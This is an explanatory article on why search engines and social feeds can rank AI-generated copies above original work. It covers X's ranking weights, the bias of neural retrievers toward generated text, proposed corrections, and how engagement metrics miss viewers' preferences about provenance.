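# How search and recommendation systems should weigh provenance when AI-generated copies outrank originals

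## How rankings are made and what provenance means

A ranking system is software that orders or selects items for a person, such as web search results, posts in a social feed, or the next video in a list. Because far more items exist than anyone can look at, the software scores each one, usually by how well it seems to match a query or how likely the person is to click, like, share or keep watching, and puts the highest-scoring items first. Provenance is the record of who made an item, with what tools, and from which earlier works. An item can score well whatever its provenance. Generative AI makes this a practical problem because a model can rewrite an article or imitate a picture, song or video in seconds, and the copy then competes with the original for the same place in the list.

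In mid-2024, WIRED writer Reece Rogers searched Google for "adobe train ai content" to find the latest on Adobe's AI policies, and saw his own article in second place. The top result, according to Inquirer's *AI-generated spam ranks higher on search engines than originals* (2024), was a slightly altered copy of his article on a website full of AI-generated material. The site's copies kept whole quotations from the originals, as Eaton noted in *Google Searches Prefer AI Spam to Real Content*, and some carried AI-generated artwork. Other articles on the site came from Reuters and TechCrunch.

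The copy ranked first even though it included the most basic piece of provenance, a link at the bottom to the WIRED story. Google had also just completed an update, on 19 April 2024, that by its own figures cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45 percent, more than the 40 percent it had expected. Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, told WIRED that it was "hard to answer specifically why it's happening". WIRED's headline was "Adobe Says It Won't Train AI Using Artists' Work. Creatives Aren't Convinced." The copy's headline used "content" instead of "work", so it contained all four words of Rogers's query, while WIRED's contained three. Nobody outside Google can tell whether that one word decided the order.

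A single search is also little evidence of how often this happens. In January 2024 the technology news site 404 Media had found several such copies in Google News, including a Star Wars article on a site called Worldtimetodays.com that closely resembled one Distractify had published a day earlier. Google told Gizmodo that the copying sites appeared only for "artificially narrow queries", including ones that filtered out the original by date. That objection is fair for the Star Wars example, since the search covered only the past 24 hours, but it doesn't apply to Rogers's search, where the original ranked one place below the copy. A good rank also may not bring many readers. Someone answering for Examiner.com, another copying site, told 404 Media that more than 400 stories had attracted fewer than 1,000 visits.

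### Gathering and scoring

The social network X has disclosed an unusual amount about how its ranking system works. X (2026) published an outline of its "For You" feed in May. In August, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, it added the core ranking code, including the weights it gives to different signals.

The first stage gathers candidates, and an original left out here cannot be ranked later, however well it would have scored. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the person follows. Others come from a search over all posts. One model turns the person's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers match best. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after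 scoring and 35 reach the feed. Instagram's Explore page also narrows its pool in stages, which Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* calls retrieval, early-stage ranking and late-stage ranking. An older account, VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI technology behind Instagram Explore*, described the page narrowing 500 candidates to 150, then 50, then 25. Web search starts from the query instead, and the model that picks the candidate pages, the retriever, can favour AI-generated text over human text with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias.

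Next, each remaining candidate gets a score. In general form the score is a weighted sum:

Score = w₀ × relevance + w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Relevance is an estimate of how well the item fits the query or the person's interests. Each P is the predicted probability that the person will take a certain action on the item, and each w is the weight given to its term. Search relies more on the relevance term, while feeds rely more on the action terms. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the words of the query, the relevance and usability of pages and the expertise of sources among its search factors. X's feed formula has only action terms, with negative weights for actions such as blocking or reporting. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions as specific as whether someone will turn on a video's sound. It also lists a prediction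 of how informative a post is, which is based only on a large language model's assessment. A faithful rewrite of a post should score about as well on informativeness as the original.

Suppose a photographer posts a picture and another account posts a generated imitation of it. The probabilities below are invented. The weights are those Mick took from X's code in late 2026 and reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

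| Predicted action | Weight | Original | Generated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Tap "not interested" | −55.72 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.0668** | **0.0703** |

The copy scores 0.0035 higher than the photograph. The whole difference comes from one extra like for every two hundred viewers, perhaps because the copy has slightly stronger colours. That is enough to rank it higher, because sorting keeps the order of the scores and discards the size of the gap. If the cut-off for the feed falls between the two scores, people see only the copy.

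The actual weights are less settled than the table suggests. According to Mick, a user who went through the code with an AI model's help, the "not interested" weight was −43.2 in August. Frequent changes are normal, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of an earlier release. The weights also don't show where the probabilities come from. Before the August release, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* cautioned that X had left out the training data and the final model.

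### Adjustments and eligibility

X designed its scoring model so that a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. This makes scores consistent and lets the software reuse them. It also prevents the model from comparing a copy with its original during scoring, even when both are in the candidate pool. Any such comparison has to happen after scoring.

After scoring, the list is re-ranked. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X lowers the second and later posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow by 0.75, and favours variety over posts that are too similar. The 0.75 multiplier alone can reverse the order in the example above. For someone who follows only the photographer, the copy's score drops to 0.0527 and the original comes first. For someone who follows only the copying account, the original drops to 0.0501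 and falls further behind. X's ranking therefore already depends on factors outside the content, and one of them, whether the person follows the account, changes the scores much more than the difference between the two pictures did.

The multiplier also cuts the scores of reposts from accounts the person follows by a quarter, but it doesn't apply to those accounts' "original posts", X's term for posts that are neither replies nor reposts. The awkward side effect is that the system penalizes the one kind of copy for which it has an exact record of the source, while an imitation uploaded as a new post keeps its full score with the uploader's own followers unless another rule lowers it.

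Rules against duplicates do not obviously help the original. One of X's early filters removes posts with the same ID number, but a picture uploaded again gets a new number. Mick found another rule, built but switched off, that would keep only the highest-scoring copy of an image in each feed, regardless of which was posted first. Google similarly shows only the most relevant of several very similar web pages. Practical Ecommerce's *How Google Detects Duplicate Content* points out that Google's guide does not specify how the system chooses. If the copy is chosen, the original is worse off than Rogers was, because it does not appear even in second place.

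Eligibility rules decide whether an item may appear. On X they form a separate system, which can allow a post, put it behind a notice that the viewer taps through, or hide it. The system applies 26 fewer checks when the viewer follows the author. It can be stricter with strangers' posts because wrongly hiding one harms the viewer less than wrongly hiding a post from someone they follow. A post can therefore lose its recommendation eligibility, meaning that it reaches only its author's followers. Platforms can apply their rules on generated content through eligibility or through the ranking score.

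Originals can disappear from a list even when no AI is involved. In January 2024, topic searches on Google News did not show 404Media's investigations of the AI company CivitAI, but did show other people's articles summarising them. Outsiders cannot tell which stage was responsible.

### Four separate properties

Complaints about "AI content" in rankings often combine several objections. An item's maker may be a person, an AI model or both. The item is either first or derivative, meaning that an earlier work supplied its reporting, footage, performance or ideas. It may be authentic, meaning that it is what it presents itself as, or deceptive. Its information may be accurate or inaccurate. Four hypothetical items show how freely these properties combine.

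| Item | Maker | First or derivative | Authentic or deceptive | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful AI translation of a news report, labelled as a translation | AI | Derivative | Authentic | Yes |
| The same report, retyped by a human plagiarist under a new byline | Human | Derivative | Deceptive | Yes |
| Eyewitness account that an AI model polished | Both | First | Authentic | If the witness saw correctly |
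| Generated picture of a flood, posted as a photograph | AI | First | Deceptive | Depends on whether the flood happened |

A rule that demoted everything made with AI would lower the translation, which may be the only version some readers can understand, and the eyewitness's account, which contains information nobody else has. It would not affect the plagiarist's copy. Favouring first versions would demote that copy but not the flood picture, because there is no original to rank above it.

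Authenticity is also different from accuracy. A witness who honestly misremembers the time of an accident writes an authentic account that contains an error. An AI-generated picture of a flood is fake even if the flood happened and the caption is true.

The four look like one because the worst cases fail on all of them. The Star Wars article on Worldtimetodays.com was apparently AI-written, plainly derivative, and ran with the same author photo as the piece it followed. It addressed its readers as "war of stars fans", presumably because software had replaced words without regard to the name. The site's listed author had published more than 40 articles in 24 hours.

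The first property is also a matter of degree, and the platform can change it. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes Google's experiments with using language models to rewrite publishers' headlines in search results. An article written entirely by a person can therefore reach readers under a machine-written headline.

A complete and truthful provenance record would establish who made an item and what it derives from. It would expose deception only if someone compared the record with how the item is presented. It would not establish accuracy, since a well-documented photograph can carry a false caption. Real records are seldom complete, even with signed metadata (content credentials) or hidden watermarks.

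### When history should count

Google's public position treats who made a page differently from who published first. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company focuses "on the quality of the content, rather than how it was produced". But Google's guide to its ranking systems says that they aim to show original reporting ahead of pages that merely cite it. Google's *Elevating original reporting in Search* says that the people who rate search results for the company are instructed to give their highest rating to news reporting that provides "information that would not otherwise have been known".

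Analyzing a text alone cannot establish whether it is the original, since the same paragraphs may appear first in WIRED and be copied on another site the next day. Google also judges which page is the original separately from ranking, so a page it considers the original can still rank below a copy. In an answer quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, the company said that search results do not indicate which page its systems consider the original source.

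There is a reasonable case for ranking the copy first. Someone who wants to know what Adobe promised learns nearly the same thing from either page, and if the copy answers the query a little better, the ranking has worked for that search. Rogers replied that publishers who lose readers to copies have less reason to produce good work. The score for today's search doesn't include that effect, because it falls on articles nobody has written yet. The flood picture raises a different problem, because people share it believing it is a photograph. The predicted shares that raise its score therefore depend on a false belief about its provenance.

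The eyewitness and the translator support the opposite conclusion, since both used AI and neither has cheated anyone. Any ranking rule has to apply to all of these items at once, usually without information about which is which. If an item's content already scores well, when should its history change its rank?

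## Why search models can score generated text above the original

In laboratory tests, many neural search models rank a language model's rewrite above the human text it came from, although people who compare the two see no difference in relevance. This source bias puts originals at a disadvantage before a ranking system considers engagement or anything else. Researchers disagree about what causes the bias, and what search engineers can do about it depends on the cause.

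### How a retriever scores a passage

Older search software matches words. Under BM25, the best-known formula of this kind, a passage scores well if it contains the words of the query, especially the rare ones. A neural retriever tries to match meanings instead, by comparing lists of numbers, or vectors, as X's candidate search does. An encoder, which is a language model adapted for the purpose, produces a vector for the query q, often with 768 entries, and the same encoder or a second one produces one for each passage d. The score is the inner product of the two vectors:

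s(q, d) = h_q(q) · h_d(d)

The software scores a passage by multiplying its vector and the query's vector entry by entry and adding up the products. For a query vector of (1, 2), a passage at (1, 3) scores 7 and a passage at (3, 1) scores 5. Passage vectors don't depend on the query, so a search engine can compute them in advance. But because each passage has the same vector in every search, a trait unrelated to any of the queries, such as smooth prose, can shift its score on many of them at once.

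Engineers usually start from an encoder that has learned from unlabelled text, then fine-tune it on queries paired with relevant passages. The standard collection is MS MARCO, in which annotators marked passages that answer search questions. For each query, the training software takes one marked passage, the positive d⁺, and some other passages, the negatives. It then computes

P(positive) = exp s(q, d⁺) / Σ exp s(q, dᵢ)

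where the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. Contrastive training adjusts the encoders to push this probability towards 1. Nothing in the procedure specifies why the positive is the right answer. Any feature that separates positives from negatives will raise the probability, whether it is the subject of the passage or the polish of its sentences.

The negatives come from two main sources. In-batch negatives are passages that annotators marked as relevant to other queries in the same training batch. Hard negatives are passages that a search for the query returns but nobody marked as relevant to it.

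### Measuring the preference

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic test. It used 5,183 scientific abstracts from the SciFact collection and 109,739 Wikipedia passages from NQ320K. Llama 2 rewrote every text, and ChatGPT also rewrote the SciFact abstracts. Both models were given only the text and an instruction to rewrite it, so they could not tailor their rewrites to the test queries. The researchers then mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran the usual test queries.

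They also asked people to compare 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was generated. Most raters judged the two texts equally relevant in all the SciFact pairs and 98 percent of the NQ320K pairs, and equally well written in 86 percent of the SciFact pairs and 90 percent of the NQ320K pairs. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues, which is a weakness, but the rewrites mostly changed only some of the vocabulary.

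All four neural retrievers favoured the rewrites on both collections. One of them, ANCE, put a relevant original first for 15.3 percent of SciFact queries and a relevant rewrite first for 24.7 percent. BM25 put originals first more often than Llama 2's rewrites, 26.7 percent to 21.0 percent, but put originals and ChatGPT's rewrites first equally often. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) likewise reports that the preferences of word-matching methods vary.

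Retrieving with BM25 doesn't protect originals if a neural model sets the final order. Many search systems pass the retriever's results to a re-ranker, a slower model that reorders them. When Dai and colleagues had a re-ranker called monoT5 reorder BM25's top 100 results, originals came first for 19.7 percent of queries and rewrites for 39.7 percent.

They summarised such gaps in a measure called Relative Δ:

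Relative Δ = (H − L) / (½ (H + L)) × 100%

H is the retrieval score for human-written passages, and L is the score for generated ones. Both use NDCG, a standard measure that gives relevant results more credit the higher they appear. NDCG@1 counts only the first result, and NDCG@5 counts the first five. To compute H, the software treats every generated passage as irrelevant. To compute L, it treats every human-written passage as irrelevant. A negative Relative Δ means that generated passages ranked higher.

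*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested a retriever called Contriever on SciFact's 300 queries before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Before fine-tuning, a relevant original came first for 83 queries (27.7 percent) and a relevant rewrite for 68 (22.7 percent). The difference of 15 queries, divided by the mean of 75.5, gives +19.9 percent, in favor of originals. After fine-tuning, the counts were 72 and 93, which gives −25.5 percent, in favor of rewrites.

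Xion and Nejdl omit the ½ from their printed formula, but their reported values include it. Without it, Contriever's change would be from +9.9 to −12.7. They also report −117.2 for another model, which the printed formula could not produce because its minimum is −100.

The other measure in this debate looks only at who wrote the top results. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compute each source's share of the top k places, weighting rank i by wᵢ = 1/log₂(1 + i):

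NDSR(source) = Σ wᵢ over that source's results / Σ wᵢ over all k results

ΔNDSR = NDSR(human) − NDSR(generated)

The result ranges from −1, when generated text fills every place, to +1, when human text does. For the top five places the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which sum to 2.95. Suppose generated passages hold ranks 1 and 3 and human passages hold the rest. The human share is 1.45/2.95 and the generated share is 1.50/2.95, so ΔNDSR@5 is −0.02. It is negative even though human passages fill three of the five places, because the top place has so much weight. Swapping the first two results would raise it to +0.23.

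Relative Δ and ΔNDSR measure different things. Relative Δ counts only relevant passages, and it can become very large when a retriever finds few of them. ΔNDSR also counts irrelevant results.

### Predictable prose or labelled data

Dai and colleagues suspected that generated text suits neural retrievers because it is more predictable. Perplexity measures this. For a text of n words,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

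where p is the probability a language model assigns to each word. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words. Language models mostly write likely words, so their texts score low. On the MS MARCO passages Huang and colleagues measured a mean of 15.0 for human text and 11.1 for Llama 2's rewrites.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity-Trap* that low perplexity causes the bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different temperature settings, which control how often the model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity, and ANCE gave those versions higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three collections. Since a model wrote all these versions, human authorship could not explain the differences in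 their scores.

The second piece of evidence was a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote it. The second estimates how the relevance score changes with that predicted perplexity. The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection.

The regression is weaker evidence than it looks because it attributes the whole score gap between generated and human documents to perplexity, including any part that comes from other differences in style. The source is a single yes-or-no variable, so the estimate equals the score gap divided by the perplexity gap. The temperature experiment doesn't have this problem, although temperature also affects properties of a text other than its perplexity.

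Wang and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason. Encoders such as BERT first learn language by filling in hidden words. Under three simplifying assumptions, the gradient of the retrieval loss with respect to a document's vectors is a positive multiple, entry by entry, of the gradient of the word-filling loss:

∂L_retrieval/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L_language/∂d, with every entry of K positive

A change that makes a document's words easier to predict also raises its relevance score, under certain assumptions. These are that the vectors of a query and a relevant document point the same way, that the matrix that turns vectors back into words is semi-orthogonal, and that fine-tuning leaves the link between encoder and word predictor intact. If the argument holds, the bias toward generated text comes from pre-training, and better language models make retrievers both better and more biased.

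Xion and Nejdl tested the first part of that prediction by measuring retrievers before any training on labelled queries. The results for Contriever, in Relative Δ at NDCG@1, show how much depends on the training that follows.

| Contriever's fine-tuning data | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human text from the collection tested | −16.5 | +96.4 |
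| Generated text from the collection tested | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Before fine-tuning, Contriever favoured human text on both SciFact and NQ320K. Another retriever, E5, favoured generated text on SciFact (−117.2) and human text on NQ320K (+51.0). If the bias came simply from pre-training, it should have been more uniform across retrievers and collections.

Huang and colleagues found the same in a broader test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured generated text in all 70 combinations, with statistically significant results in 61. Five general-purpose embedding models and three unsupervised retrievers gave mixed results. When the researchers fine-tuned the three unsupervised models on MS MARCO, Contriever's ΔNDSR@5 on that collection fell from +0.280 to +0.012. This drop of 0.268 is slightly larger than the change from swapping the first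 two results in the example above.

Both papers report exceptions to the shift towards generated text, though they describe it as consistent. In Huang and colleagues' tests, 34 of 42 combinations of model and dataset shifted towards generated text. The other eight shifted towards human text, and all eight had started out favouring generated text. Xion and Nejdl's three exceptions among eight combinations also started with a strong preference for generated text. E5's preference on SciFact, for example, weakened from −117.2 to −37.7. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO seems to leave retrievers with a moderate preference for generated text, whichever side they start from. Some of Xion and Nejdl's values also rest on very few successes. One model in the AugTriever family put a relevant passage first for 47 percent of SciFact queries before fine-tuning and 9 percent after it.

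Perplexity predicted relevance scores poorly in closer tests. Xion and Nejdl reattached a word predictor to each retriever's encoder and counted how often the lower-perplexity passage in each pair got the higher relevance score. Chance would give 50 percent. Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, which clearly favoured SciFact's generated passages, reached 46.1 percent. This result is not decisive, because the word predictor may work badly on an encoder that fine-tuning has changed. But Huang and colleagues, who measured perplexity with separate language models, found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across about 57.6 million query–passage pairs. The correlations in the temperature experiment were much stronger partly because they compared averages, which hide the variation between individual documents.

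Greater accuracy doesn't seem to require greater bias toward generated text. BGE, a general-purpose model, was more accurate than DRAGON, one of the retrievers trained on relevance labels, on seven of Huang and colleagues' 14 datasets and less accurate on the other seven. DRAGON favoured generated text on all 14, while BGE favoured generated text on seven and human text on seven.

The evidence favours training data as the main cause, with low perplexity as one of the traits that retrievers learn from it, but two results conflict. In Xion and Nejdl's tests, fine-tuning on NQ320K's human text shifted all four models strongly towards human text. Huang and colleagues tested a public retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ320K, and it favoured generated text on all 14 datasets, with an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263. The two studies may have used different negatives, and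 Xion and Nejdl tested their models on the same collection they had trained them on. Neither paper explains why human-written training data can have opposite effects.

### The shortcut in the training data

Huang and colleagues' explanation starts from the best score that contrastive training can reach. Up to a constant for each query, it is the logarithm of how much more common a passage is among positives than among negatives. If m stands for a passage's meaning and a for its surface traits, that score splits into two parts:

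s*(q, d) = log [p₊(m | q) / p₋(m | q)] + log [p₊(a | q, m) / p₋(a | q, m)]

The first part is the relevance that engineers want. The second is zero if positives and negatives with the same meaning have the same surface traits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of positives and 40 percent of negatives are smoothly written. The second part then adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the score of every smooth passage and subtracts 0.41 from the score of every rough one. A rewrite that smooths a rough passage without changing its meaning gains 0.81. When several passages answer a query about equally well, that gain can decide which ranks first.

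In MS MARCO, the passages that annotators marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Generated passages have lower perplexity than human ones, by slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Relevant and generated passages also both use somewhat rarer words. These differences are modest, and perplexity and word rarity are only examples that are easy to measure.

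To look for other shared traits, the researchers computed the average shift in vectors from a non-relevant passage to a relevant one, and from a human passage to its generated rewrite. On most datasets, the two shifts were closer in direction than almost any pair of random vectors would be. In these retrievers, rewriting a passage therefore changes its vector somewhat as making it more relevant would.

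In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) trained simple classifiers to estimate how likely a document was to be judged relevant from its vector alone, without any query. The estimates carried over to documents the classifiers had not seen. Relevant documents with low estimates were harder to find, though this effect was weaker and less consistent in BM25. Annotators had tended to mark comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics as relevant, and had often left niche, fragmentary or highly technical documents unjudged.

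A preference for comprehensive, self-contained text is awkward in a search engine meant to show original sources. A witness's first account of an accident is often fragmentary, and a new research result is usually technical. A language model asked to explain either one will tend to produce a comprehensive, self-contained summary. The retriever may then score the summary higher for its form, even when the original answers the query equally well. A summary written by a person would have the same advantage, so the preference is not strictly about AI.

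### Removing the bias

If mismatched training passages cause the bias, choosing negatives that resemble the positives should reduce it. Huang and colleagues trained the same encoder with different negatives and averaged the results over 14 datasets.

| Negatives used in training | ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Hard negatives, taken only from passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |
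| In-batch plus ordinary hard negatives | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Ordinary hard negatives only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

Switching from the usual mixture to in-batch negatives removed about three quarters of the average preference and lowered retrieval quality by 0.018. The negatives in the second row come from a search for the query, as ordinary hard negatives do, but annotators had marked all of them as relevant to something. The preference was as weak as with in-batch negatives, so it depended on the kind of passage used, not on how the software found it.

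Nearly all of the loss in quality comes from four datasets with only 43 to 54 queries each, which makes the average noisy. But these datasets also have many passages labelled relevant for each query, so they may detect a real loss that the others miss.

The researchers' second method needs no retraining. They took 1,100 pairs of human and generated passages from datasets other than the one under test and averaged the differences between their vectors. This gave a direction n of length 1. They then removed that direction from every passage vector v:

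v′ = v − (v · n) n

Averaged over all 14 datasets, 13 percent of the bias remained for ANCE and 68 percent for DRAGON, with the other three retrievers in between. Huang and colleagues do not report retrieval quality for this method, but the method seems likely to reduce it, because they had shown that this direction overlaps with the one that separates relevant passages from others.

Wang and colleagues' correction, known as CDC, adjusts the score instead of the vectors:

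corrected score = score − β × PPL

Here β is the effect of perplexity, estimated by regression on 128 training examples. It is usually negative, so the formula adds points for unpredictable text. On DL19, a set of general web queries, CDC moved a BERT-based retriever from −23.7 to +5.9 in Relative Δ while quality rose from 75.9 to 77.7. It did less well in other cases. On a collection of scientific papers, it pushed ANCE from an almost neutral −1.6 to +26.3. On a collection about COVID-19, the BERT retriever's quality fell from 53.7 to 45.9, though every other loss was below two points. Typing errors and garbled sentences also raise perplexity, so a copying site could in principle earn points by making its text worse.

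Huang and colleagues compared their vector method with CDC on five datasets and found that 51.2 percent of the bias remained after the vector method and 64.5 percent after CDC. Most of that difference came from one of the five retrievers, ANCE, for which 14 percent remained after the vector method and 83 percent after CDC. For three of the other retrievers, the two methods' results were within two percentage points of each other.

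Dai and colleagues had earlier proposed penalising a model during training whenever it scores a generated passage above its human counterpart. As they increased the penalty's weight, ANCE's Relative Δ on SciFact went from −47.0 to +14.9 and eventually to +134.7, while quality on purely human text held up. An engineer can therefore choose almost any balance between the two sources, and the strongest settings amount to a policy of favouring human text.

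These corrections change how much style counts in ranking. Unlike an authenticity term, they don't use a passage's origin when ranking results, so a human plagiarist who writes smoothly and a careful original author both lose the same advantage as a language model. Even a perfect correction would only bring a faithful copy level with its original, and the system would still need another way to decide which to rank first.

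### From rewritten pairs to real pages

Nearly all these figures come from laboratory collections in which each human passage has one generated version. This pairing makes the comparison fair because any difference in rank must come from the wording. It also makes the collections unlike the web, where a copy may omit things, add mistakes or target a particular query, and where generated pages can accumulate in an index without a human counterpart. Live search engines also use signals that these experiments leave out.

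The generated passages were usually shorter than the originals, and earlier research had found that retrievers can favour short texts, so length might have contributed to the preference for generated text. Huang and colleagues tested this by making versions with the same meaning that were 3 to 45 percent longer than the human passages. The preference weakened, often by a lot, in retrievers trained on relevance labels, but it persisted on most datasets.

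The age of the writing models is harder to correct for. Llama 2 wrote most of the generated text. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 on SciFact, the bias was closer to zero for five of six retrievers, and one of the five switched to a slight preference for human text. Huang and colleagues repeated part of their study with Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, and the average preference was smaller than with Llama 2 for all five retrievers, though still present. Newer models may write in ways that these retrievers favor less, but it would be risky to assume so because these tests used only plain rewrites, and someone who wants a page to rank can ask a model for much more.

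### Images, videos and AI judges

Image retrievers work in much the same way, with one encoder for the query text and another for the image. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to these models and found that they prefer AI-generated images. Gao and colleagues reported a similar preference for AI-generated videos in 2025, according to Xion and Nejdl. It is less clear whether labelled training data is also the cause for images and videos, because the experiments that separated the causes used text.

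Platforms increasingly use language models to judge content, as Instagram does to predict how informative a post is. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues borrowed a design from research on employment discrimination. They had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products, and between academic papers, using descriptions written by either a person or a language model. The models tended to choose the items with generated descriptions.

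*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that included human judges for comparison. For each of eight research projects, a researcher and three AI models from 2025 each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans out of 5 without being told who wrote them.

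| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The reviewers all gave the human-written plans about the same score and disagreed almost entirely about the AI-written ones. Both AI reviewers gave their highest average score to plans by ChatGPT, so they were not simply favouring their own maker's products. They also correctly identified every plan as human-written or AI-written. The gap remained when a model scored the plans before guessing who wrote them, although a model could still respond to a familiar style without being asked about it.

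Bias is one possible explanation, but these plans, unlike the rewritten passages, also differed in content. Under the scoring guide, plans earned top marks for naming datasets, software and computing needs precisely, and the AI reviewers noted exhaustive lists of tools as a mark of AI-written plans. Human reviewers noticed that some of the methods and tools were irrelevant or made no sense. The AI reviewers may therefore have applied the guide more literally, rewarding lists that an expert would discount. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a preference for AI style, because it covered only eight projects and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. A platform could separate the two for its own ranking model by having it score matched pairs like those of Dai and colleagues, in which only the wording differs.

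## How engagement targets reward cheap substitutes in feeds

A feed's software mostly maximises predicted engagement, so one extra like for every two hundred viewers was enough to put the generated imitation above the photographer's picture. Some of those viewers might have preferred the real photograph if they had known which one it was, but they didn't know, so their likes didn't reflect that preference.

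### What clicks cannot record

Suppose people like 6 percent of the pictures they take for photographs, and 4 percent of equally attractive pictures they take for AI-generated ones. Suppose also that they judge each picture correctly with probability r. The like rates are then:

Photograph: 6r + 4(1 − r) percent

Generated picture: 4r + 6(1 − r) percent

The difference is 2(2r − 1) percentage points. It is the full 2 points when viewers always judge correctly and zero when they guess, however strongly they feel about AI. When viewers guess, more training data would not help, because their preference is missing from the data. Labeling generated pictures in the ranking model's input would not help either, because training gives no weight to a label that doesn't affect likes.

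The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human work. Of the studies' 34 accuracy estimates, eight were clearly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and one was clearly below it. Voices were easiest to judge, with all three estimates clearly above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

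These counts may make people look slightly worse at spotting AI work than they are. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of people judging, and some studies had very few, so two poetry critics who both spotted the AI poem do not count as clearly above chance. Neither do two admissions raters who were right 97 and 99 percent of the time. Most of the other estimates are therefore inconclusive and do not prove that people guess. Still, average accuracy across the studies of application statements and academic writing was only 58 percent. If viewers judged pictures that well, the difference in likes would be 0.32 points, less than the imitation's half-point lead.

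Feeds probably make AI-generated content harder to spot, because people scrolling through them are usually not looking for fakes. In one study that Ramos includes, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people without that warning. Accuracy also depends on the generator. In another of the studies, participants recognised 64 percent of AI-generated images overall, but only 29 percent of those made with the model FLUX.1-dev.

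This makes the trade-off between engagement and authenticity look worse than it is. If a platform tested a rule that put the photograph first, the average score at the top of the feed would fall from 0.0703 to 0.0668, or 5 percent. The test would measure that loss but not the benefit to viewers who wanted a real photograph. If every viewer knew which picture was real, the 2-point preference would outweigh the imitation's half-point lead, and the same rule would raise engagement. The trade-off is real only when viewers know a picture is generated and still prefer it.

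A platform could instead measure longer-term behaviour, such as whether people still open the app after several months. That might catch some of the damage if people tire of being fooled. But a person's decision to leave reflects thousands of items, so it would be hard to trace to the generated ones.

### What people say they want

Labels let people act on their preferences about origin, but people don't always use them well. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. Participants saw the same comments with different descriptions of who had written them, or with none, and rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale.

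| Description of the author | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy received similar ratings under every description, so the "human" labels made people more forgiving of bad arguments without helping them recognise good ones. Participants who saw those labels also trusted the commenter more and finished about three minutes sooner. The AI label changed ratings little compared with no label. The study didn't measure clicks, but it suggests that a "made by a person" mark could raise engagement with human work regardless of its quality.

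Even when people can see what they are getting, what they click on (their revealed preference) can differ from what they say they want (their stated preference). In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, in random order, whether they wanted to see more like it.

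People rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated it 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement-based ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

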